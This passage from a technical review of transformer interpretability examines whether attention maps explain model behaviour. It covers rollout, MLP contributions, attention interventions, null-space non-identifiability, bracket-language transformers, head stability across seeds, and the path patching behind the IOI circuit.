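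Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients and with blank-out scores, a form of leave-one-out, better than raw attention did. They also tested a variant called attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. Attention flow spreads its scores over more tokens than rollout does.

Rollout makes strong assumptions, mainly that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights (*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, 2023). It therefore ignores the value vectors and the MLP blocks. Using a factor of 0.5 assumes that attention and the residual stream matter equally at every position, and averaging over heads brings attention sinks back into the scores. The scores also don't depend on which answer one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation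 Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. In the IOI case, rollout would give "Mary" the same score whether one wanted to explain the logit for "Mary" or the logit for "John". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for what happens to the model's hidden states.

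In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) examined the mixing directly and found that by the middle layers, the vector at a position had become much less similar to the embedding of the word that started there. This weakens the case for linking two words because a deep layer has a high weight between their positions. It doesn't prove that the original word is unrecoverable, since a layer can re-encode a word in a new direction without losing it. Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. An orderly map is therefore weak evidence that a head captures a relation between words.

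### What the MLP blocks add

An attention map doesn't show the MLP blocks, which can decide whether a model gets an answer right. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word, for example "Paris" for the capital of France. When the model would have given the forbidden word with a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, it still used the word in 44% of samples.

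The balance of the model's attention between "Paris" and "Do not" does not seem to explain why it fails. The forbidden word received more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. On the prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, its average share of attention was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes.

The outcomes differed in what the late layers wrote into the residual stream. Rana split the forbidden word's logit into direct contributions from each block. On the same high-pull prompts, the contributions in the last layer were:

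| Outcome | MLP block | Attention block |
|---|---|---|
| Model used the forbidden word | +12.4 | −0.8 |
| Model avoided it | +9.7 | −1.2 |

Without the instruction, the two groups of prompts had nearly identical contributions. So the attention block's output differed by half even though the average weights on the instruction were almost the same. Different value vectors could explain this, or a few heads' weights could have changed without moving the average.

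Rana then patched activations from a run without the instruction into a run with it, at the position where the answer begins. In the successes, patching the residual stream after the last layer raised the probability of the forbidden word by 0.38, while patching any one layer's attention output changed it by 0.10 at most. So no single layer's attention output at that position carries most of the instruction's effect. The residual stream patch doesn't isolate the effect of the MLPs, because the residual stream collects the output of both attention and MLP blocks. These results come from one model giving one-word answers.

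### Does behaviour follow attention?

Dangal and Shakya tested whether changing a model's attention changes its behaviour. They focused on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help a model carry context forward. They added a bonus to the attention score of every such token, before the softmax, in all layers and heads of four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. The largest bonus raised average attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in Llama 3.2 1B.

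GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement in performance. OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta, gained a little at short distances and lost a little at longer ones. Llama 3.2 3B seemed to get worse, though that result rests on two random seeds. By contrast, inserting new commas at likely clause boundaries did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than inserting random words at random places. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, not how much attention they receive.

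The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the bonus was the same for every head and so could not strengthen a useful head without also disturbing the others. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. They cite a memory test in which OPT-1.3B picked the right name 84% of the time at a distance of 80 tokens, against 58.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. They say this contradicts what one would expect from the models' attention, but attention fades more slowly with distance in OPT-1.3B, so one would expect it to do better.

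In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found a case where attention does track errors. They gave models statements of the form "I believe that X" followed by "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answer no when X is false, apparently because they answer whether X is true instead. In all ten open-weight models tested, the last token of the prompt gave the claim a larger share of its attention when the model then answered wrongly. The difference was significant in nine, and it remained so after Nguyen and Salim controlled for the claim's length.

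They then lowered the attention scores from the answer to the claim while the model was writing. They chose the strength of the change for each model on 50 questions and measured accuracy on 900 others, half with true claims and half with false ones. Five of the ten models show the range of results (the attention figures are for false claims only):

| Model | Attention to claim, right answers | Attention to claim, wrong answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
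|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.016 | 0.022 | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.054 | 0.071 | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 0.038 | 0.071 | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.011 | 0.016 | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.015 | 0.015 | 40.1% | 37.7% |

Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly improved. Its accuracy at judging whether the claims were true fell by just one point, so the intervention hadn't simply made it more likely to say yes. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had the largest relative difference in attention but didn't improve. An attention weight can therefore be a good predictor of an error even if changing it doesn't correct the error. The intervention also didn't change how the model processed the prompt, so other positions could already have picked up information from the claim before the answer began. A plain instruction not to check facts worked much better, raising average accuracy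 on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think".

Experiments can establish which genes affect which others, so biology offers an outside check on attention maps that is seldom available for language. Geneformer is a transformer that reads the genes active in a cell much as a language model reads words, and some biologists treat its attention weights as a map of gene regulation. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulation. He then removed heads and tested how well attention still predicted which genes respond when experimenters silence another gene. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a gene that responds scores higher than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

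The intact model scored 0.704. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score significantly, to 0.697, but removing the 50 heads that best matched the database lowered it only to 0.701, which was not a significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads most aligned with known biology matter less causally than random ones.

His own controls make that hard to accept. Removing 50 random heads had no significant effect either. Flattening the attention of the best-matched heads changed the model's output 23 times as much as flattening that of random heads, so the model does use them for something. The test score is also computed from attention weights, apparently those of layer 13, which removing heads from a later layer can't change. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14 did not change the score at all.

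Another of Kendiukhov's results is more secure. Three simple statistics about each gene, such as how much its activity varies, predicted the responses with an AUROC of 0.895, and adding attention changed this by −0.0004. The attention maps matched known biology to some extent but did not improve this prediction.

### Heads whose maps hold up

Some heads do behave as their maps suggest. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) summarises the best-known cases. Clark and colleagues found that some heads in BERT attend to a fixed offset, such as the previous token. Others follow a particular grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. No single head covered several relations. Vig and Belinkov found that attention in a transformer language model matched grammatical structure best in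 the middle layers, while early layers attended more by position.

These findings are more reliable than a single suggestive heatmap because they rest on many sentences, with linguists' annotations as the correct answers. They show what a head attends to, but not whether the model uses the grammatical information in its predictions.

For induction heads, researchers have also tested how the model uses the information a head attends to. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "Aunt Sally" occurred earlier and "Aunt" comes up again, the head attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and raises the logit for "Sally". These heads are easy to spot on an attention map because the weight falls on the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The map doesn't show how the head finds that token. The head needs a key that marks "Sally" as the word after "Aunt", and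 the embedding of "Sally" doesn't contain that information.

### Why a head attends where it does

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their team's earlier attribution graphs showed how features inside a model influence one another on a given prompt, but treated the attention weights as fixed. For the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph showed only that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The new method explains the attention score, which the softmax turns into a weight, in the following steps.

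1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. This is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that researchers label by looking at the texts on which it is active.

2. Write the residual-stream vectors at the two positions as sums of features. Let the gathering position have features u_i with strengths a_i, and the position it gathers from have features w_j with strengths b_j. A constant term and an error term cover whatever the features miss.

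3. Substitute these sums into the score. Because the score is a product of the two vectors, it splits into one term for every pair of features:

   score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_i W_Q W_Kᵀ w_jᵀ) / √d + terms for the constants and errors

4. Sort the terms by size. If a feature for "a name should come next" has strength 2, a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 3, and the head's matrices give the pair a match of 0.5 (after dividing by √d), the pair adds 3 to the score. A negative term lowers the score and so discourages attention.

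5. Work out which heads matter for the answer. For a source feature v_s and a target feature v_t in the next layer, with strengths a_s and a_t, each head's share of the influence is

   a_s a_t (v_s W_V W_O v_tᵀ) × (attention weight between their positions)

Kamath and colleagues call this share the head loading, and it includes the value side of the head. They compare only adjacent layers because the number of routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers in between.

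6. Change the features that the list picks out, and check whether the attention and the answer change as predicted.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, one group of heads first copies information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" that follows it. Their attention scores are high mostly because first-name features at "Sally" match features at the previous word for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." The position of "Sally" then carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads search both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, and attend to "Sally".

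To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only when calculating the attention scores in the chosen heads. Those heads could still copy the same information from "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This confirms that the pattern on the map matters to the answer and shows what produces the pattern.

Getting this effect required altering between roughly 3% and 10% of the model's heads. When one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads seem to start doing so in its place. Fewer than half as many changes were enough when the attention weights of all other heads were frozen.

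An attention map averaged over heads could look much the same for two questions even when the answers depend on which heads attend. For example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues expected it to work out the banana's colour and compare that with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it does. Instead, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and other heads do so when they don't. The first group writes a signal for a match into the residual stream, and the second writes one for a mismatch. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads moved their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

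The method explains attention scores, but the weight at a position also depends on the scores of every other position it competes with, and researchers still have to look through those by hand. In many recent models, the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens, through a separate calculation that the features don't capture. Error terms can also make it hard to trace where a feature came from. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the team found heads that attend to whichever option carries a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option changed the model's choice. They could not fully trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

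## How different attention patterns can produce the same behaviour

Even if we can explain why a head attends where it does, a different attention pattern might have produced the same behaviour. Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights that gave a BiLSTM the same prediction. In a transformer, this is possible partly because of simple algebra inside a single head. Separately trained networks can also learn different ways of solving the same task.

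### One output, many sets of weights

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, ask whether a head's output determines its attention weights. Write T for the matrix VW_O, which has one row per token, so that the head's output is AT. Now change the weights by some matrix Ã for which ÃT = 0. Then

(A + Ã)T = AT

and no later part of the model can detect the change. The possible rows of Ã make up what mathematicians call the left null space of T.

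In BERT-base and GPT-2 small, a head that gathers from more than 65 tokens has infinitely many alternative sets of weights that give exactly the same output. T has a row for each of the n tokens, but every row comes from a value vector of 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows can be linearly independent. The null space therefore has at least n − 64 dimensions. The new weights must also add up to 1, which leaves at least n − 65 dimensions. None of the weights may be negative, but the softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so a small enough change keeps them all positive. The 14-token IOI sentence is too short for this argument to apply, but a text of 512 tokens, the most that BERT accepts, leaves at least 447 dimensions in which the weights can vary.

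Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an output of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Moving equal amounts of weight from the two outer tokens to the middle one never changes the output. The middle token's weight can therefore be almost anything between 0 and 0.8, so it could be the darkest word in a heatmap or nearly blank.

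Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that lies in the null space and displaying what is left, which they call effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matches raw attention on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, but the correlation falls as texts get longer. The large weights on the separator token in the middle layers disappear. This agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the separator's high weights multiply short vectors. However, effective attention weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as proportions.

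### An attempt to restore uniqueness

Naim and Asher (2024) dispute this argument in *On explaining with attention matrices*. They hold that weights with many equivalents cannot give a faithful explanation, because such an explanation has to support claims of the form "if the attention had been different, the output would have been different". They object that a null space doesn't show that any alternative weights satisfy the softmax's constraints, but Brunner and colleagues had already shown that some do, with the argument about small changes. Naim and Asher's own second proposition also says that the weights are non-unique under the same condition, when the text is longer than the head dimension plus one. The two papers therefore agree that alternatives exist, and the useful part of the reply is a proposal for choosing one representative from each set of equivalent weights.

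Naim and Asher call their representative efficient attention. It removes only those changes that preserve both the output and the total of 1. For the three-token example, either of the original sets of weights leads to the same results:

| | Token with value 0 | Token with value 1 | Token with value 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of raw weights | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Another set of raw weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
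| Effective attention | 0 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Efficient attention | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 1 |

Efficient attention can be negative, so unlike ordinary attention, it is not always a probability distribution. With the same three values, raw weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 have an efficient attention of 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Naim and Asher's proof that efficient attention is never negative is therefore wrong.

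In the table, the token with value 0 adds nothing to the output, yet efficient attention gives it the largest weight and effective attention gives it none. So a rule that always picks the same representative makes the weights reproducible, but it doesn't make them a measure of importance. Brunner and colleagues had considered this variant but set it aside because they could not see how to interpret it.

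Naim and Asher tested their method on Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, not on full transformers. Replacing the raw weights with efficient ones hardly changed the predictions, as the algebra requires. They also report that the original and adversarial networks have nearly the same efficient attention, but one of their own measures suggests otherwise. It gives 0 for identical weights and about 0.7 for equally long vectors with nothing in common. The distance between the original and adversarial networks' efficient attention was 0.15 on AG News, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on 20 Newsgroups. There was no strong reason to expect a match, because the projection depends on the hidden states, and each adversary has its own hidden states.

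Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raise a better objection to Brunner and colleagues in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*. A head has to compute its attention weights from queries and keys, so it cannot produce every set of weights that adds up to 1. If each key has 64 numbers, the matrix of attention scores can have a rank of at most 64. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on IMDB reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative attention matrices for each. They then worked backwards through the softmax to find the scores each alternative would need. Every alternative needed a score matrix with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

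This makes Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about hand-set weights precise. It doesn't establish that the weights are unique, since random sampling could easily miss rare alternatives that a head can produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to non-uniqueness. The null space shows that raw weights contain detail that doesn't affect the output. Finding out whether training actually leads to different attention patterns requires training many networks on one task.

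### A task with a known solution

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this using brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. (This is a different Wen from the one who studied attention ranks in 2022.) A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested sequences of brackets of one or more types. With round and square brackets, "[()]" belongs to the language and "([)]" doesn't. The depth at any point is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. Wen and colleagues limited this depth, just as nesting in human languages is limited in practice. The transformer has to predict the next bracket.

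The difficult part is knowing which type of bracket may close next. After "([][]", only a round bracket can, because the "(" at the start is the only bracket still open. A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing it when its partner arrives. The top bracket is then always the next one to close. The corresponding attention pattern puts each position's weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had observed such stack-like patterns in trained transformers and proved that two layers are enough to implement them. Someone who found this pattern on a heatmap would reasonably think they had found the algorithm.

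Wen and colleagues first analyse mathematically which attention patterns can solve the task. They consider a two-layer transformer with a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth. This assumption makes the task easier for the second layer, which receives only the information it needs.

### Why matched pairs must cancel

The answer is a balance condition. Take any opening bracket and the closing bracket that matches it, and let e_open and e_close be their vectors after the first layer. Let e_1 and e_2 be the vectors of any two closing brackets that might be gathering information, each with some bracket still open around it. Then the second layer must satisfy

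(e_open − e_close) W_K W_Qᵀ (e_1 − e_2)ᵀ = 0

An opening bracket may receive a higher or lower attention score than its partner, but the difference between the two scores must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them.

The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for showing what simple machines cannot recognise, and goes as follows.

1. Take a sequence in which some bracket is still open, and insert a matched pair such as "[]" in the middle. The pair opens and closes again, so the right prediction at the end stays the same.

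2. Insert β copies of the pair. If the rest of the sequence contributes a vector v to the attention sum at the last position, and each pair contributes w, the sum is v + βw.

3. Layer normalisation rescales this sum to a fixed length. If w isn't zero, the rescaled vector gets closer and closer to w/|w| as β grows, and v drops out.

4. But v is the only part of the sum that records which bracket is still open. Two sequences that need different closing brackets would end up with the same prediction, so a model that is right at every length must have w = 0.

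5. The contributions of "[" and "]" therefore cancel exactly. Each contribution is a value vector multiplied by the exponential of an attention score, so the gap between the two scores must equal the logarithm of the ratio between the lengths of the value vectors. That ratio doesn't depend on which position is gathering, and the balance condition follows.

For example, suppose v is (0, 1) when a round bracket is open and (0, −1) when a square bracket is open, and w is (0.1, 0). With no pairs inserted, the two vectors point in opposite directions. With 1,000 pairs, the rescaled vectors are (1.00, 0.01) and (1.00, −0.01), and the MLP block that follows can hardly distinguish them.

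The condition is necessary if every bracket's value vector contributes something. It is also sufficient if the other weights, including those of a six-layer MLP after the attention, are chosen suitably. Many attention patterns meet the condition, and most of them look nothing like a stack.

The simplest pattern is uniform attention, in which every position gives equal weight to itself and everything before it. All the scores are equal, so every gap is zero and the condition holds. In the first layer, opening brackets count as +1 and closing brackets as −1. Comparing their total with the contribution of the start token, which appears exactly once, gives the depth. In the second layer, each combination of bracket type and depth has its own direction. An opening bracket adds a vector in that direction, and the matching closing bracket subtracts it. For "([][]", everything cancels except the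 contribution of "(", which the MLP uses to determine the bracket's type. Wen and colleagues also trained transformers with attention fixed to be uniform, and these got more than 99% of predictions right.

A heatmap of this model's attention would be a uniform colour. The model cannot work without attention, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's reason for setting aside datasets on which equal weights did well doesn't apply here. But it can work without giving any position more attention than another, because the value vectors and the MLP alone distinguish the brackets.

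Trained networks are never perfect at every length, so Wen and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If the error on sequences of length N is small enough, a matched pair's leftover contribution, relative to that of the brackets that matter, is at most a constant divided by N. But the error must be very small. With two bracket types and an even chance of opening or closing, the permitted error shrinks by a factor of 16 for every added bracket. When the depth limit is 4, the permitted error is around 10⁻⁴⁰ even for the shortest sequences the theorem covers. No real training run comes near this, so researchers can use the theorem to decide what to measure in trained networks, but it guarantees nothing about them.

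### One weight matrix is not enough either

Some researchers inspect weight matrices instead of attention maps, and Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about this approach. It concerns any transformer with L layers whose weight matrices aren't too large, and a second, somewhat wider transformer with 4L layers whose weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. With high probability, one can make the second imitate the first as closely as desired by setting some of its weights to zero and leaving the others untouched, without any training.

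This is possible because a large random network has so many weights to choose from. For example, to imitate a connection of strength 0.42, one might keep two parallel paths with strengths of 0.83 and −0.41 and delete the rest. The proof uses two random layers to imitate each original layer in this way. It prunes the remaining layers until they pass their input on almost unchanged, and these layers can sit anywhere in the stack.

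We therefore cannot tell what the whole network computes by studying a single matrix. For any matrix in the random network, and any two transformers that compute different things, one can prune the random network to imitate either transformer so that the chosen matrix looks the same both times.

The theorem shows that a subnetwork with a given behaviour can exist inside an untrained network, which is a good reason to include random networks as controls when testing a pruning method. It doesn't rule out learning something from subnetworks, just as reading code is still useful even though two different programs can share a subroutine. The construction also needs a modified form of layer normalisation that pruning can switch off, which isn't used when training networks in practice.

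### What training actually finds

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training favours the stack even if many unreadable solutions exist. They trained transformers with two layers, one head and vectors of 50 numbers on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. The networks had to predict the last bracket of sequences that end with a closing one. All of them got at least 97% right, but their second-layer attention was mostly not stack-like. It changed with the random starting values, the learning rate and the position encoding.

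Wen and colleagues measured these differences by attention variation, which is the sum of the squared differences between two attention maps for the same input. They averaged it over networks with 40 different initialisations, all reading "]](((())))":

| Networks | Average attention variation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Ordinary, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
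| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

A total of 2.2 over 16 brackets is small in absolute terms, since a single pair of rows that put all their weight on different tokens would differ by 2. But the comparison with random patterns shows that one trained network's attention map is little better than a random map for predicting another's.

Other tests gave larger differences. On sequences with brackets still open, the variation reached 14.51 without position encoding, because some networks attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first. In three-layer networks, third-layer variation was between 23 and 26, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. First-layer attention was nearly identical across these networks and close to uniform.

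Brunner and colleagues' counting argument can't account for this, because it requires a sequence to have more tokens than each value vector has numbers. These sequences had fewer than 28 tokens, and the value vectors had 50 numbers. The networks must therefore have learned different values or different MLPs as well. Some of the variation may still be unimportant, since a measure based on raw weights counts attention sinks fully even when they have little effect on the output.

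The 0.24 fits the theory poorly, because Wen and colleagues prove the balance condition for networks with a minimal first layer, and these are the networks that learned nearly the same pattern each time. They suggest that the constraint guides training towards a narrower set of solutions. Even in these networks, different first-layer encodings and learning rates gave visibly different patterns, most of them not stack-like. But evidently, training doesn't necessarily find a wide range of solutions just because many exist.

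Wen and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times longer than those in training. Accuracy was well below what it had been on short sequences, and among networks with a minimal first layer, those that violated the balance condition more did worse. The researchers then added a training penalty for any difference between a network's outputs on a sequence and its outputs on the same sequence when several nested pairs of brackets come before it. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences.

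The improvement is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because the penalty also directly trains the network to ignore irrelevant brackets, which would help with long inputs whatever mechanism the network uses. On sequences with unclosed brackets, violations no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

### Readable patterns that do nothing

An attention pattern can also be easy to read and have nothing to do with the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, which it did with over 96% accuracy. Copying needs no parsing, and no attention either, since the residual stream already carries each token to the output. Yet one layer attended to a particular type of bracket and another to closing brackets, so anyone looking at these maps would suspect that the network was parsing the brackets.

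Researchers disagree about whether readable heads tend to be the important ones. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads one at a time in BERT, the most important head in a layer was usually not a readable one. When Voita and colleagues removed heads gradually and let the others adapt, most of the remaining heads had a recognisable role, such as following a grammatical relation. Wen and colleagues conjecture that both results are right, and that whether the important heads are readable depends on whether the other heads can adapt. However, heads that have adapted may no longer do what they did in the original model, so their roles may not explain how that model works.

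### How far the result reaches

The bracket networks are tiny, so extending the result to larger ones takes some care. Wen and colleagues point out that a bigger transformer can always reproduce a smaller one's solution by letting its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, so increasing the size adds possible solutions without removing any. This doesn't show which solutions training would find. The proof also uses a slightly unusual layer, which normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. In a standard GPT layer, balance is no longer enough for perfect predictions at every length, although networks with standard layers learned patterns that were just as hard to read.

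Transformers trained on a harder bracket task do learn the stack. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) also used two layers and one head, but with 20 bracket types and depths of up to 10. In the networks with vectors of 64 numbers, closing brackets put between 0.98 and 0.997 of their second-layer attention on the last unmatched opening bracket, and this was stable across random seeds. On still harder versions of the task, blocking that connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014. The intervention confirmed that the heatmap showed the mechanism correctly.

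Neither paper explains why the outcomes differ. One possibility is that the vectors in the larger task have too few dimensions for the cancelling solution. That solution gives every combination of type and depth its own direction, which takes 8 directions in Wen and colleagues' main task and 200 in the larger one. Eight directions fit easily in vectors of 50 numbers, but 200 cannot all be at right angles in vectors of 64, so attending to the right bracket may be more practical. If so, readable attention should be more common in networks that have few dimensions for the number of combinations they must track. Nobody seems to have tested this.

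Sharma and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to make a verb agree with its subject in simple template sentences. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks. The fourth had presumably learned another way to reach the same answer.

Real language models seem to fall somewhere in between. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-type models from different random seeds, 50 times for each design with up to eight layers and five times for those the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each head in one model with the head in the same layer of another model whose attention maps were most similar over 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these matches was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Longer prompts lowered the similarity, and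 weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small, raised it considerably.

These figures may overstate how stable the heads are, since choosing the best match raises the score and two heads that both attend mainly to the first token will look alike whatever else they do. The instability is important because, in deeper layers, the least stable heads tended to matter more to the model than other heads in their layer. The residual stream varied much less between models than the heads did, as one would expect if different heads can deliver similar information.

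Heads of the same kind can also appear in different positions in different models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models trained from several random seeds. It finds that these heads appear at about the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but in different positions in the network. The claim that such models develop previous-token heads may therefore hold for many models, even though a claim about "head 5 in layer 3" applies only to one.

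Wen and colleagues criticise "myopic" methods, which examine a single attention map or weight matrix without the rest of the network. They say their results don't contradict circuit-level work on a particular model. In the uniform-attention network, for example, the attention map is useless on its own, but the value vectors show that matching brackets cancel, and tracing the result through the MLP shows how the network identifies the bracket left over.

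Analysing the whole computation can succeed for very small networks. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained transformers into short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. It recovered a program of a few lines from a one-layer network trained on brackets nested at most two deep, and the program matched all of the network's predictions. The program covers the attention, the MLP and the output together, but it describes only that network. A correct account of one network also doesn't rule out other circuits within it that pass the same tests.

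## Finding a circuit by swapping activations

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand. They started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backward, identifying which earlier heads influenced the parts they already understood. Other researchers have since automated this search, and the fastest algorithms replace most of the patching with estimates computed from gradients.

### Path patching

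Ordinary activation patching mixes a head's direct influence with its influence through later heads. If patching a head in layer 5 lowers the logit for "Mary", that head might itself write "Mary" into the residual stream, or it might affect where a head in layer 9 attends. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these effects. It changes only what one head, the sender, contributes to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the queries, keys or values of later heads, or the model's final output.

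1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and save all activations.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and save those activations too.
3. Run the IOI sentence again with every head frozen at its value from step 1, except the sender, which gets its value from step 2. The MLP blocks recompute as usual. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, replace only the receiver's input with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

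With the other heads frozen, the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and MLP blocks. If the logit difference drops sharply, that path carries information the task needs. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The activations from steps 1 and 2 can be reused for every path, so testing another path takes only two forward passes (runs of the model).

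### From "Mary" back to the second "John"

With the final output as the receiver, only a few late heads mattered much. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.) These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name movers.

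To check whether the name movers copy names, they took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix, and looked at which tokens scored highest. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that lowering the logit makes the model less confident and so reduces its loss in training when it is wrong.

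Name movers would copy "John" just as readily, so something must direct them to "Mary". Wang and colleagues used path patching to look for heads that affect the name movers' queries and found four, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on the second "John". When they replaced what all four heads send to the queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues call the four S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the subject of the second clause.

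These heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To find out, Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original run. Swapping "Mary" and the first "John" reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. Replacing all the names with random ones does the opposite. The average logit differences were:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
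|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The position and name signals both affect the logit difference, but position has more than twice the effect. The logit difference is roughly 2.31P + 0.99T, where P is 1 or −1 for an original or reversed position signal, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or reversed name. The position signal seems to be relative, since a longer opening before the names left the logit difference unchanged.

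The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from heads operating at the second "John". Path patching into their values revealed two kinds. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John", and depend on previous-token heads that have marked "went" as following "John". Induction heads normally help predict that a sequence will repeat, but here their output indicates an earlier position. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect.

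This result identifies the information that the TransformerLens patches showed moving from the second "John" to the final "to" at layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are. The model detects the repetition at the second "John" and passes on mainly the name's earlier position, along with some information about which name it was.

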